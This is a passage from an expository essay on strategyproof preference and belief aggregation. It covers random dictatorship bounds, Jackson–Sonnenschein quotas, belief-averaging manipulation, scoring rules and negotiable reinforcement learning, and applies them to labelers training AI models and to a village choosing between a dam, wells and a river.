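Preventing such lies can also lower the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* labelers, a strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total. For methods that don't use chance, this follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which the method must either obey one labeler or choose between only two outputs. Suppose it obeys the first labeler, who slightly prefers one output to another. Everyone else loves the second output and gets nothing from the first. The total reward is then 1, although nearly *k* was possible.

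The proof that extends the bound to methods that use chance has a gap. It assumes that Gibbard's theorem on lotteries allows only mixtures of dictatorships and two-action rules, but the theorem also allows rules that consult one person without always giving them their first choice. One such rule picks a labeler at random and then tosses a coin between that labeler's two favourite outputs. In the proof's test case, every labeler has a different favourite, and all of them share a second choice that they like almost as much. The rule picks the shared output half the time, so it gets about half of the best total, however many labelers there are.

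The bound still holds, because *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) gives a simpler argument that covers every rule that uses chance. Suppose *k* people each want a different action and care about nothing else. Whatever chances the rule assigns, at least one of these actions has a probability of at most 1/k. Now suppose the person who wants that action values it a million times as much as anyone else values theirs. The rule can't respond by making the action more likely, because then that person would claim to value it that much even when they didn't. The group therefore gets hardly more than 1/k of the best total. The argument also applies to labelers, because their rewards can differ in size in the same way.

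If no score is negative, a random dictatorship with equal odds always achieves at least 1/k, since each person has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite action. So when there are at least as many actions as people, no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee more than this random dictatorship.

### What rescaling the scores buys

That argument needs one person to care vastly more than the others. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, rule this out by rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, as the valley does. They then ask what share of the best total a strategyproof rule can guarantee. For three actions and a large number of voters, they found:

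| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| Pick an action at random | 0.333 |
| Random dictatorship | about 0.5 |
| Best rule that uses only rankings | between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| Best rule that uses one randomly drawn person's scores | more than 0.660 |
| Any strategyproof rule | less than 0.94 |

A random dictatorship comes close to its worst case when half the voters put the dam first, the other half put the river first, and everyone likes the wells almost as much as their favourite. The valley is far from this case, and a random dictatorship there gives an expected total of 2.03, or 97% of the best total of 2.1.

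The guarantee of more than 0.660 comes from mixing random dictatorship with a lottery that Feige and Tennenholtz designed. The lottery draws one person and looks at α, the score that this person gives to their middle action. The chances of the three actions are then:

- favourite: (4 − α²)/6
- middle action: (1 + 2α)/6
- least favourite: (1 − α)²/6

If the lottery draws Ana and she honestly reports 0.7 for the wells, the dam has a 58.5% chance, the wells 40% and the river 1.5%, which gives her an expected value of 0.865. If she reports 0.5, the dam's chance rises to 62.5%, but the wells fall to 33.3% and the river rises to 4.2%, so her expected value is 0.858. The same lie that won her the dam under the summed rule now slightly lowers her expected value.

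To get this information from her, the group has to risk leaving the river untouched when she prefers both other actions. It has to take a similar risk even when everyone agrees on a favourite, so the lottery doesn't contradict Hylland's theorem, which covers only rules that always pick a unanimous favourite.

The guarantees shrink as the number of actions, *m*, grows. For large *m*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen suggest picking a random action three times in four, and otherwise drawing a random person and picking at random from their √m favourites. This guarantees at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the best total. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2019) raised the guarantee to the order of 1/m^(2/3). Lee's rule is a random dictatorship half the time, and otherwise picks at random from the drawn person's m^(1/3) favourites. No strategyproof rule that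 uses only rankings can improve on that order. With 1,000 actions, there are groups for which no such rule gets more than 5% of the best total.

These guarantees depend on the number of actions, *m*, whereas the 1/k bound depends on the number of people, *k*. A referendum with three options and a million voters does much better with rescaled scores. But an AI model can give a practically unlimited number of responses, so a guarantee that shrinks as *m* grows is weak there, and the 1/k guarantee from a random dictatorship may be better.

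### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k bound by assuming more about what the model can do. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates how much weight each labeler puts on each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model behaviour that scores best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

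The main assumption is that developers can adjust every feature independently. The model then only needs to know whether to turn each feature up or down, and the median settles that by majority. A labeler who wants more of a feature can't gain by overstating how much, for the same reason that Ana couldn't raise the median dam height by claiming 60 metres. If the method knew the reported weights exactly, it would be strategyproof. In practice it has to estimate them from noisy comparisons, and a labeler might profit from the errors. With high probability, labeler *i*'s gain from lying is at most a constant times

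κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor κ_i is smaller when labeler *i*'s comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour more thoroughly. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

The loss in total reward also shrinks as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. But one part of the bound on this loss grows as k/√n, where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing.

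The assumption about features is hard to meet. A chatbot usually can't make its answers much shorter and more thorough at once. In the valley, the group could represent anyone's scores, including Ben's, by treating each action as a separate feature. But those features wouldn't be independent, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely.

### A lottery inside one model

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of shared features. They treat the model's work as a series of choices between two responses and measure how much better off each person is than if the model had chosen at random.

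In this setting too, a strategyproof method has to deploy a single model behaviour that every person likes best on their own menu. Finding all such methods is a long-standing open problem, even for ordinary lotteries, so Wojtowicz and colleagues study some simpler families of methods.

One such rule is voting by issues, which settles each choice between two responses by a separate vote. The vote can take many forms, provided that gaining a supporter never lowers a response's chance of winning. People can only say which response they prefer, so they can't exaggerate. A person's welfare is a sum over all the choices, so they do best by voting honestly on each. If a response's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, the result is a random dictatorship. Gibbard's theorem would rule out most of the other forms if people could have any preferences at all, but here their utilities have to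 fit the shared features.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a random dictatorship can be run with one model, instead of a separate model for each person and a draw to decide which one to use. Because the model can answer with some randomness, a single setting of its parameters can give every person the same expected welfare as the draw would. In some cases, such as when everyone agrees on every choice, the model can only come arbitrarily close to that welfare.

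A random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible welfare in this setting, which is worse than the 1/k bound, because people can end up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The worst case arises when a large majority slightly prefers a response that badly hurts a few people. Wojtowicz and colleagues used data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, where this pattern didn't generally arise and the losses were limited. But some of the 2,387 people who rated chatbot responses would have been worse off than with randomly chosen ones.

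Their results also suggest that ordinary training may be harder to manipulate than Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples imply. Developers often pool comparisons without tracking who made them. If labelers answer without noise, and the training questions resemble those the model will face in use, this amounts to voting by issues and is strategyproof. Each comparison records only which side a labeler takes, so labelers can't overstate the size of a reward as the liars in the earlier examples did. But the result assumes that the model keeps choosing at random, in line with the votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite other work that found that standard training implicitly uses the Borda count, the rule under which the burger lovers gained by lying about pizza.

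Wojtowicz and colleagues don't consider manipulation a major issue for chatbots and other current AI platforms. They expect it to matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions and people argue openly about how those algorithms should behave. They didn't test this judgement.

### Rationing strong claims

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) proposes that a group making many decisions limit how often each person can claim to care strongly. Each person then has a limited number of strong claims to use in place of money.

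Suppose Ana and Ben face two yes/no decisions, whether to widen the road and whether to move the market. Each is equally likely to be for or against each change, and equally likely to care a little (worth 1) or a lot (worth 2). If they vote on each decision separately and toss a coin when they disagree, each gets their way three times in four. Asking them how much they care wouldn't help, because both would always say "a lot".

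Now suppose each person must mark one decision as important and the other as minor. When they disagree on a decision, whoever marked it as important wins, and if they marked it the same way, they toss a coin. Ana wants both changes, and the road is worth 2 to her and the market 1.

| | Chance of the road | Chance of the market | Ana's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
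| Marks the road as important (honest) | 0.875 | 0.625 | 2.375 |
| Marks the market as important | 0.625 | 0.875 | 2.125 |

Honesty is now Ana's best choice, and she does better than under separate votes. However, this depends on what she expects of Ben, so the rule isn't strategyproof. If she knew he also wanted the road, she would mark the market as important.

If Ana cares a lot about both decisions, the rule forces her to understate one. This matters less when there are more decisions. With 100 of them, each person has to mark exactly 50 as important. Ana will usually care a lot about close to 50, so on average she has to mismark only about four. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved a general version, in which people report all their preferences and each preference must appear as often as expected. The fraction of decisions on which anyone has to lie shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, where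 K is the number of decisions. As K grows, the results approach whichever efficient outcome the group chose to aim for. A person who is as truthful as the quota allows gets close to their intended share, whatever the others do.

Linking a few decisions can be enough to get most of the benefit. In another of their examples, two people repeatedly decide who gets an object that is worth either 1 or 10 to each of them. The best possible average total is 7.75 per object. Deciding each object separately gives 5.5, linking two decisions gives 7.19, and linking six gives 7.69.

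*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one detail by showing that people may lie more often than the quota forces them to. Suppose someone faces three similar choices and must name the dam, the wells and the river as their favourite once each. They want the dam in the first two cases and the wells in the third. They could meet the quota with one lie, by naming the river in the second case. But if they would hate to get the river there, they might name the wells in the second case and the river in the third, which makes two lies. The share of lies still shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

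### What the group has to know first

Setting the quotas requires knowing how often each person will hold each preference. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Linking Mechanisms*, note that with many decisions quotas can achieve the same results as payments, but only if the designer knows the situation precisely. A later version of the paper, *Quota Mechanisms*, compares a quota to a mandatory grading curve. The later version also gives a limit on the errors a quota can cause when there are few decisions, and proves that no rule without payments can guarantee fewer.

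Yes/no votes can require less knowledge. If people are as likely to be strongly for a proposal as strongly against it, the group can ask everyone to rank the decisions by importance and settle each tie in favour of whoever ranked that decision higher. Casella's storable votes are less restrictive still, since a person can skip one vote to cast two in a later one. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that storable votes can leave everyone better off than separate votes, but don't always.

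The theorem also assumes that preferences are independent from one decision to the next and from one person to another. Ben's may not be, because the ancestors' goodwill could affect his view of every decision. If he cares equally strongly about all the decisions, the group learns nothing from his ranking of them. In groups of three or more, the rule also has to prevent collusion, so when reports match each other suspiciously well, it replaces them with random ones. If Ana and Chen share a world model, their honest reports might match closely enough to be replaced.

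Rationed claims need no exchange rate between Ana's coins and Ben's merit, because when Ana marks a decision as important, she compares it only with her other decisions. But people have a reason to save a claim only if later decisions matter to them. If Ben believes that the dam would drive the ancestors away for good, he will use his strongest claim to stop it and won't mind having none left.

The valley also has only one decision of this kind to make. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest that a group could instead link separate aspects of one decision, such as where to put the wells and who digs them. Their theorem would apply only if each person's preferences about one aspect don't depend on how the other aspects are decided.

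## False reports of belief

Ana's score of 0.7 for the wells is the probability she gives the aquifer of being sound, multiplied by what working wells would be worth to her. Under the rules so far, the group collects only this product. It could instead ask for beliefs and values separately, combine everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities and their values into one set of values, and then score the actions itself. The two methods can lead to different choices even when everyone is honest, and they reward different lies.

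### One report, two possible lies

Suppose a dry summer has lowered Ana's estimate of the chance that the aquifer is sound to 0.5. She values working wells at 1, so her true score for the wells is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but she reports 0.4. She may be pretending that working wells are worth only 0.8 to her, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Or she may be pretending that the aquifer has only a 0.4 chance of being sound, since 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the group collects only scores, it receives the same number and takes the same action in both cases, so no rule based on scores alone can punish one lie without punishing the other.

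Asking Ana about more actions wouldn't settle which lie it was. The obstacle is state-dependent utility, which means that an outcome may be worth more to a person in some states of the world than in others. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains the difficulty with one line of algebra. Take a person with probabilities p and values u, and any other probabilities q, where neither p nor q rules out any state. Then

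Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ_s q(s) · [p(s)/q(s) · u(f(s))],

where f(s) is the outcome of action f in state s. The left side is the person's score for f. The right side is the same score, but it belongs to someone with different beliefs, whose values are larger in the states they think less likely and smaller in the others.

In the original example, Ana gives the aquifer a 0.7 chance of being sound, and the dam is worth 1 to her either way. A neighbour might give it a 0.5 chance but value any water supply more if the aquifer is sound. Say the dam and the wells are each worth 1.4 to her if it is sound, and 0.6 and 0 if it is not. She scores the dam at 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1 and the wells at 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. These are also Ana's scores, so the two will always make the same choices even though their beliefs differ.

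Bets don't solve this either. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman who believes her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together. If it is worth three times as much, she will pay up to 0.25 for a ticket that pays 1 if he recovers, and an observer would conclude that she gives him a 25% chance. The example goes back to letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Savage. Savage admitted that the problem was serious but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

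Some theorists have replied that wrong probabilities don't matter, since they predict a person's choices just as well as the right ones. A group can take the same view if it only adds up scores, but not if it wants to combine beliefs, because the numbers it averages may partly measure what people care about.

Tsakas proposes asking about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband was in a drug trial and had an equal chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so her bets on that question reveal what she believes. If she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10% to 30%, she will give the placebo a 25% chance if he recovers and about a 56% chance if he doesn't. These answers average out to the known 50% only if she gives recovery a 20% chance overall. Bayes' rule then gives 0.25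 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 10% for recovery on the placebo, which matches her original belief.

People in the valley could do something similar with a survey that has a known chance of being worthless. But settling the bets requires finding out whether the aquifer is sound, and nobody will ever find out whether the ancestors are content. The method also removes only Ana's stake in the state of the aquifer, not her stake in what the group does with her answers.

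### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The main argument for separating beliefs from values is that people can agree on an action for incompatible reasons. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting. Their scores add up to 0.2 for fighting and 0 for calling it off, so a group that goes by the total lets them fight.

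They can't both be right, and no single belief about who will win would make both of them want to fight. If the group averages their beliefs, each man has an even chance of winning, and the duel has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 for each, so the group calls it off.

Gilboa and colleagues call this spurious unanimity, a term from the economist Philippe Mongin. They argue only that the men's agreement shouldn't count as society's reason for allowing the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. In their view, the group should be bound by its members' agreement only when everyone also agrees on how likely each outcome is. If everyone is then indifferent between two actions, the group should be too. They proved that a group that maximises expected value satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities and its values are each a weighted sum of its members'. Brandl (2020),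 in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, added axioms that fix the weights. The group must average everyone's beliefs with equal weight and add up their values after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1.

Like the duel, Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of their cake appealed to both of them only because their beliefs contradicted each other. A robot that averaged their beliefs and summed their values would split the cake whatever its colour, since two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. It would therefore deny them a bet that both prefer to an even split. Refusing seems right for the duel but meddlesome for the cake, presumably because only the duel could kill someone. A dam that nobody can undo is probably closer to the duel.

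### Why separation has to override somebody

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that a group can combine beliefs separately from values and still respect every unanimous preference only if it takes its beliefs from one fixed person. In their setup, the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. The group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and must never choose an action when everyone would prefer another. Mongin later showed, in Brandl's summary, that the group must adopt one member's preferences entirely unless everyone shares the same beliefs or the same values.

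The theorem doesn't apply to summed scores, since each person's values are combined only with that person's beliefs and the group never forms a belief of its own. It also doesn't apply to the approach of Gilboa and colleagues, which drops the last condition when people's beliefs conflict. Neither approach is obviously wrong, so the valley can't use the theorem to choose a design.

A more practical reason for the valley to stay with scores is that its members have different ontologies. To average beliefs, the group needs one list of states to which everyone assigns probabilities. Ana could give a probability of zero to the ancestors' existing, but she has no sensible answer to how a dam would affect their mood. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows how to represent disagreement about how things are connected, by adding a variable to the list for which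 connection holds. But everyone must still judge every variable on the list, and Ana and Ben don't agree on what belongs there.

### Which lies each design opens

If the group sums people's scores, a person who lies about the aquifer changes only their own score for the wells. If the group averages beliefs instead, the lie also changes how the group calculates everyone else's score.

Suppose Ana, Chen and a neighbour all give the aquifer a 0.9 chance of being sound. Working wells are worth 1 to Ana, 1 to Chen and only 0.1 to the neighbour, who wants the dam. With summed scores, the wells get 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 1.89, and the neighbour can lower this only to 1.80, by reporting 0. If the group averages beliefs instead, the neighbour can claim to be certain that the aquifer is cracked, which lowers the group's probability to 0.6 and the total for the wells to 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26. This lie lowers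 the total by 0.63 instead of 0.09, seven times as much, because it also discounts what the wells are worth to Ana and Chen.

Separating beliefs from values does restrict liars in another way. With summed scores, Ana can lower her score for the wells without changing her scores for other actions. If she has to state a probability for the aquifer, the group will apply it to every plan that draws on the same water, including ones she likes. But the group still has to ask for her values, and she can exaggerate them as easily as before.

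Averaging beliefs also allows manipulation without any false statement. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes a version of the duel in which the second man doesn't mind dying and may have a better weapon. Averaging the men's beliefs and values at the start gives the duel a value of −0.75, so the group forbids it. Suppose the men then learn that he has no better weapon. If the group revises the beliefs it has already averaged, the duel's value rises to about 0.08 and the group allows it. If both men revise their own beliefs before the group averages them again, the value is −0.19 and the group still forbids it. Someone who already knew about the weapon could get either result by choosing whether to reveal it before or after the beliefs are averaged.

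A geometric average solves this. For each state, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The duel is then worth 0.01 after the news, whether the group averages before or after updating on it. Dietrich proved that, under mild conditions, the only rules that keep a group consistent in this way combine beliefs by geometric averages and values by weighted sums. The conditions concern consistency and agreement, and they don't give anyone a reason to report honestly.

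### Lying to people who want the same thing

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, find that people lie about their beliefs even when their values do not conflict.

Their example involves two people with one unit of shared wealth to invest. To make it concrete, suppose they put x into an asset that pays out only if next year is dry and 1 − x into one that pays out only if it is wet. A payout of z is worth ln z to each of them, so they have the same attitude to risk. Someone who thinks a dry year has probability p then wants x to equal p. The group sets x to the average of the two reported probabilities of a dry year.

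The first person believes that the probability of a dry year is 0.3, and the second believes it is 0.4. If both are honest, the group acts on the average, 0.35. But the first person would rather it acted on 0.3, and can achieve this by reporting 0.2. The second can respond by reporting 0.6, which moves the average to 0.4. The first then reports 0, and the second reports 0.8, which keeps the average at 0.4, as the second person wants. The first would like to lower it but can't report less than 0. Neither can gain by changing their report, so this is an equilibrium.

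So two people who want the same thing, and nearly agree about the weather, report 0 and 0.8. Anyone who saw only the reports would think they disagreed sharply. Chambers and colleagues suggest that such exaggeration causes some of the apparent polarisation over health and the environment. The group acts on the belief closer to one half, because the person who holds it has more room to exaggerate. If the true beliefs lie on opposite sides of one half, the reports are instead 0 and 1, and the group acts on 0.5.

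For any number of people n and two possible states, Chambers and colleagues proved that the group ends up acting on

median(p_1, …, p_n, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n),

where p_1 to p_n are the true beliefs. In the example this is the median of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The added fractions are the averages that result when everyone reports either 0 or 1. With three people who believe 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the first two report 0 and the third reports 1. The group acts on one third, although honest reports would have averaged 0.4.

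The formula is one of Moulin's generalised median rules, with the fractions as the imaginary votes. The group could therefore announce the formula and apply it directly to people's reports. It would act on the same belief as before, but nobody would have a reason to lie, because with two states everyone's preferences over the group's belief are single-peaked.

With three states, lying can leave everyone worse off. Suppose one person gives the states probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other gives 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The average of their honest beliefs is 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In equilibrium, each person exaggerates the probability of the state that only they consider possible. The first reports 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the second reports 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The group then acts on a probability of 1/3 for each state, though both people would have preferred the honest average.

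Chambers and colleagues also looked for rules that some procedure could carry out in equilibrium. Such a rule must give the same result if people move part of the way towards the group's belief. Averaging fails this test. If two people believe 0.3 and 0.4, their average is 0.35, but it rises to 0.375 if the first person moves to 0.35. The geometric median, the belief with the smallest total distance from everyone's own, passes the test. Some procedure can therefore produce it in equilibrium for three or more people, if the number is odd. It is still unknown whether any attractive rule for three or more states is strategyproof.

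These results assume that people know each other's beliefs, that whoever runs the rule doesn't, and that people keep their beliefs after hearing the others'. If people would instead learn from one another, shared values still don't ensure honesty. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) studies voters who choose public projects and share the same values, but each have private evidence about which projects are good. It found that reporting this evidence honestly is an equilibrium in very few settings, even with only two projects of equal cost.

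Medians can also contradict each other when beliefs are connected, as they usually are in a world model. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians are not. The median output per worker is €106,000 and the median workforce is 26 million, which implies a total of €2,756 billion. The median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. The group would have to drop or adjust one of the medians, and people would then have a reason to distort their estimates of the other quantities.

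### Paying for accurate predictions

If the group will eventually learn the truth, it can reward people for having predicted it. A scoring rule S(r, x) pays someone who reported probabilities r when the outcome turns out to be x. It is proper if honesty always gives the highest expected payment:

Σ_x p(x) · S(p, x) ≥ Σ_x p(x) · S(r, x) for every report r,

where p is what the person really believes. It is strictly proper if any false report gives them less. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, mentions the logarithmic rule as a popular example. It pays a · ln r(x) + b, where r(x) is the probability the person gave to what actually happened, and a and b are constants chosen by the group.

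With a = 1 and b = 0, Ana expects −0.61 if she reports her true belief that the aquifer has a 0.7 chance, −0.69 if she reports 0.5, and −0.76 if she reports 0.9. The group can raise b so that she doesn't have to pay. The two people with the shared fund were scored with the same logarithm, but they lied because it was applied to the average of their reports and not to each person's own report.

Scoring rules assume that the forecaster cares only about the payment. Boutilier imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. If the forecaster's relative owns the hall, the forecaster has a reason to predict rain.

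Ana is in the same position. Suppose the group knows that working wells are worth 1 to her and asks only for her probability. She gets the dam if she reports anything below 0.6, and the dam is worth 0.3 more to her than the wells. A report just under 0.6 lowers her expected payment by only about 0.02. If one unit of payment is worth one point to her, the group would have to multiply the payments by 14 to deter her. If her true belief were 0.61, lying would gain her 0.39 and lower her expected payment by about 0.0002, so the payments would have to be almost 1,900 times as large. Whatever fixed multiple the group chooses, she still gains by lying if her true belief is close enough to 0.6.

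The lie may also go undetected because of the decision it leads to. Boutilier assumes that the group observes the outcome whatever it decides, as it does with the weather. But if Ana's false report gets the dam built, perhaps nobody will ever drill.

Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for how the decision affects her. The group could promise Ana one unit if it digs and the aquifer proves to be cracked. She then gets 1 from the wells in either case, as she would from the dam, so she no longer cares which one the group chooses. Adding a logarithmic payment makes honesty her best choice. But the group has to know exactly what the wells and the dam are worth to her. If it asks her, she can gain by exaggerating how bad a cracked aquifer would be for her, so she has a reason to misreport her values instead of her beliefs. When the group knows a forecaster's values only roughly, Boutilier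 proved limits on how far she will misreport and how much the decision will suffer, but the group can't guarantee honesty in general.

The payment must also be worth the same to the forecaster in every state. The woman with the paralysed husband would report 25% under a logarithmic rule as well, and Ben may think that money will be worthless once the dam is built. No such rule can score Ben's predictions about the ancestors' goodwill, because nobody can observe it.

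### Paying in influence

A group without a shared currency could reward good predictions with more say over later decisions. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, study an AI agent that does this for the people it serves. Each person i starts with a weight w_i. After the agent has taken some actions and made some observations, that weight becomes proportional to

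w_i · P_i(observations | actions),

where P_i is the probability that person i's world model gave to those observations. The agent then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the people's own scores.

The shift in weights follows from Pareto optimality, judged by everyone's initial beliefs, and it makes the cake bet possible. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake. Critch and Russell proved that no agent with fixed weights can carry out this deal. With fixed equal weights, the robot would always split the cake. A Pareto-optimal agent acts as though a hidden coin toss had determined both whose world model was true and whose values it should serve, and it learns about the toss from what it sees.

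Desai and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of an agent crossing a grid. One person believed that every move works as intended and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that a fifth of moves fail and wanted it to reach goal 2. In a world where moves never failed, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move cut the second person's weight, relative to the first's, by a fifth. After eight such moves, this relative weight had fallen to about a sixth of its original value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first person, who had thought this impossible, lost all influence at once. Desai and colleagues point out that someone in that position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

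The method penalises mistaken beliefs if the agent's observations expose them, but it can still reward a false report of belief. Suppose Alice is really 90% sure that the cake is red, Bob honestly reports that he is 90% sure it is green, and their starting weights are equal.

| Alice's reported probability of red | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | What Alice really expects |
|---|---|---|---|
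| 0.9 (honest) | Alice gets it all | Bob gets it all | 27 |
| 0.5 | Alice gets it all | They split it | 29 |

By claiming to be unsure, Alice keeps enough influence to get half of a green cake, and she still gets all of a red one. Bob expects 18 instead of 27. The lie benefits Alice because influence isn't a proper scoring rule. Once she has enough influence to get the whole red cake, more is useless to her, so she does better to move some to the green case, where she would otherwise get nothing.

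The theory rules out this lie by assuming that Alice and Bob already know each other's beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem. Critch suggests there that people might misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them, or overstate how well they would do without an agreement. The method also can't distinguish good judgement from inside information. If Bob predicted the colour well because he had already seen the cake, Alice would want to learn what he knew before agreeing to the bet. Critch proposes that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for that information.

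The people don't need to share an ontology if they agree on what the agent can do and observe. Ana and Ben could therefore use such an agent to manage the valley's water, as long as both of their world models give probabilities for readings such as well levels and harvests. If Ben expects the ancestors to ruin the harvest after a dam is built and Ana expects a normal harvest, the result will shift influence to whoever predicted it better. But if Ben says that the ancestors will be angry and give no sign of it, his model predicts the same readings as Ana's, and the ratio of their weights never changes. He can therefore make false claims about the ancestors' feelings without losing influence, as long as those claims don't change the readings he predicts.

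Influence also comes too late for a decision that the group makes only once. By the time the harvest showed whose predictions were better, the dam would already be built. A trial borehole or a season of measurements before the decision could shift the weights in time, but only between people whose models predict different results from those tests.

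## Rules that resist lies about beliefs and values together

Anyone who can lie about both beliefs and values can use whichever lie the rule fails to deter. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, asked which rules deter both lies, alone or combined, without using payments. In their model, each person reports a probability for each state and a value for each outcome, and the rule uses these reports to choose one plan for the group, which assigns an outcome to every state.

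Suppose the valley's residents can't start building until spring. They could agree now to build the dam if the first snow falls before midwinter and to dig wells if it falls later. Nobody thinks the timing of the snow affects the value of either project. But if Ana and Ben disagree about when it will fall, each can expect that their preferred project will probably be chosen.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes people could rank the plans in any order, and many of those rankings are impossible for someone who maximises expected value. For example, someone who prefers the dam to the wells after early snow must also prefer it after late snow. With two states and three outcomes there are nine plans, which could be ranked in 362,880 ways. *Strategyproof Choice of Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, notes that only 96 of those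 rankings fit a person who maximises expected value.

### Swapping early snow for late snow

Under one of their rules, Ana's favourite outcome happens by default if the snow is early, and Ben's happens if it is late. Ana and Ben swap events only if Ana thinks late snow is more likely and Ben thinks early snow is more likely.

Ana values the dam at 1, the wells at 0.7 and the river at 0, and gives late snow a probability of 0.6. Ben likes the wells best and gives early snow a probability of 0.7. If both are honest, they swap.

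| Ana's report | If the snow is early | If the snow is late | Ana's true expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Wells | Dam | 0.88 |
| Claims early snow is likelier | Dam | Wells | 0.82 |
| Claims the wells are her favourite | Wells | Wells | 0.70 |
| Claims the river is her favourite | Wells | River | 0.28 |

To see that no lie can ever help her, let E be the event that Ana ends up with. Her expected score is

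p(E) · v(dam) + (1 − p(E)) · v(wells) = v(wells) + p(E) · (v(dam) − v(wells)),

where p and v are her true beliefs and values. Her reported values have no effect on which event she gets. They only tell the rule which outcome to put there, so she should name her true favourite. The last bracket is then positive, and she wants the likelier event. Her reported belief matters only if Ben is willing to swap, and in that case an honest report gets her the event she thinks likelier. If Ben is unwilling, she keeps early snow whatever she says about the weather. The argument works for any favourite Ben might name, and it works for Ben too.

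### Every rule of this kind

Bahel and Sprumont's theorem covers all unanimous rules, meaning those that pick a plan whenever it is everyone's favourite. If there are at least three outcomes and every plan is possible, a unanimous rule is strategyproof exactly when it assigns each state to some person, whose favourite outcome then happens there, and builds the assignment from these parts:

- **Constant:** each state belongs to a fixed person, whatever anyone reports.
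- **Two-person dictatorial:** one person picks the event they think likeliest from a fixed menu, and a fixed second person gets the remaining states.
- **Two-person consensual:** two people each have a default event, and they swap if each thinks the other's event is likelier.

A rule can combine smaller rules, each covering a different group of states. For example, Chen could decide what to do if the road closes this winter, while Ana and Ben use the swap rule if it stays open. Ana and Ben would then report how likely they think early snow is, given that the road stays open.

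Each part that responds to beliefs involves only two people, because with three or more, people would care who gets the states they give up. Suppose the snow could be early, midwinter or late, and Ana gives them probabilities of 0.52, 0.12 and 0.36. She and Chen want the dam, and a neighbour wants the river, which is worth 0 to Ana. In an example adapted from Bahel and Sprumont, Ana would receive the state she reports as most likely, and the other two would go to Chen and the neighbour as follows.

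| Ana says the likeliest is | Ana gets | Chen gets | The neighbour gets | Ana's true chance of the dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (honest) | Early | Midwinter | Late | 0.64 |
| Late | Late | Early | Midwinter | 0.88 |

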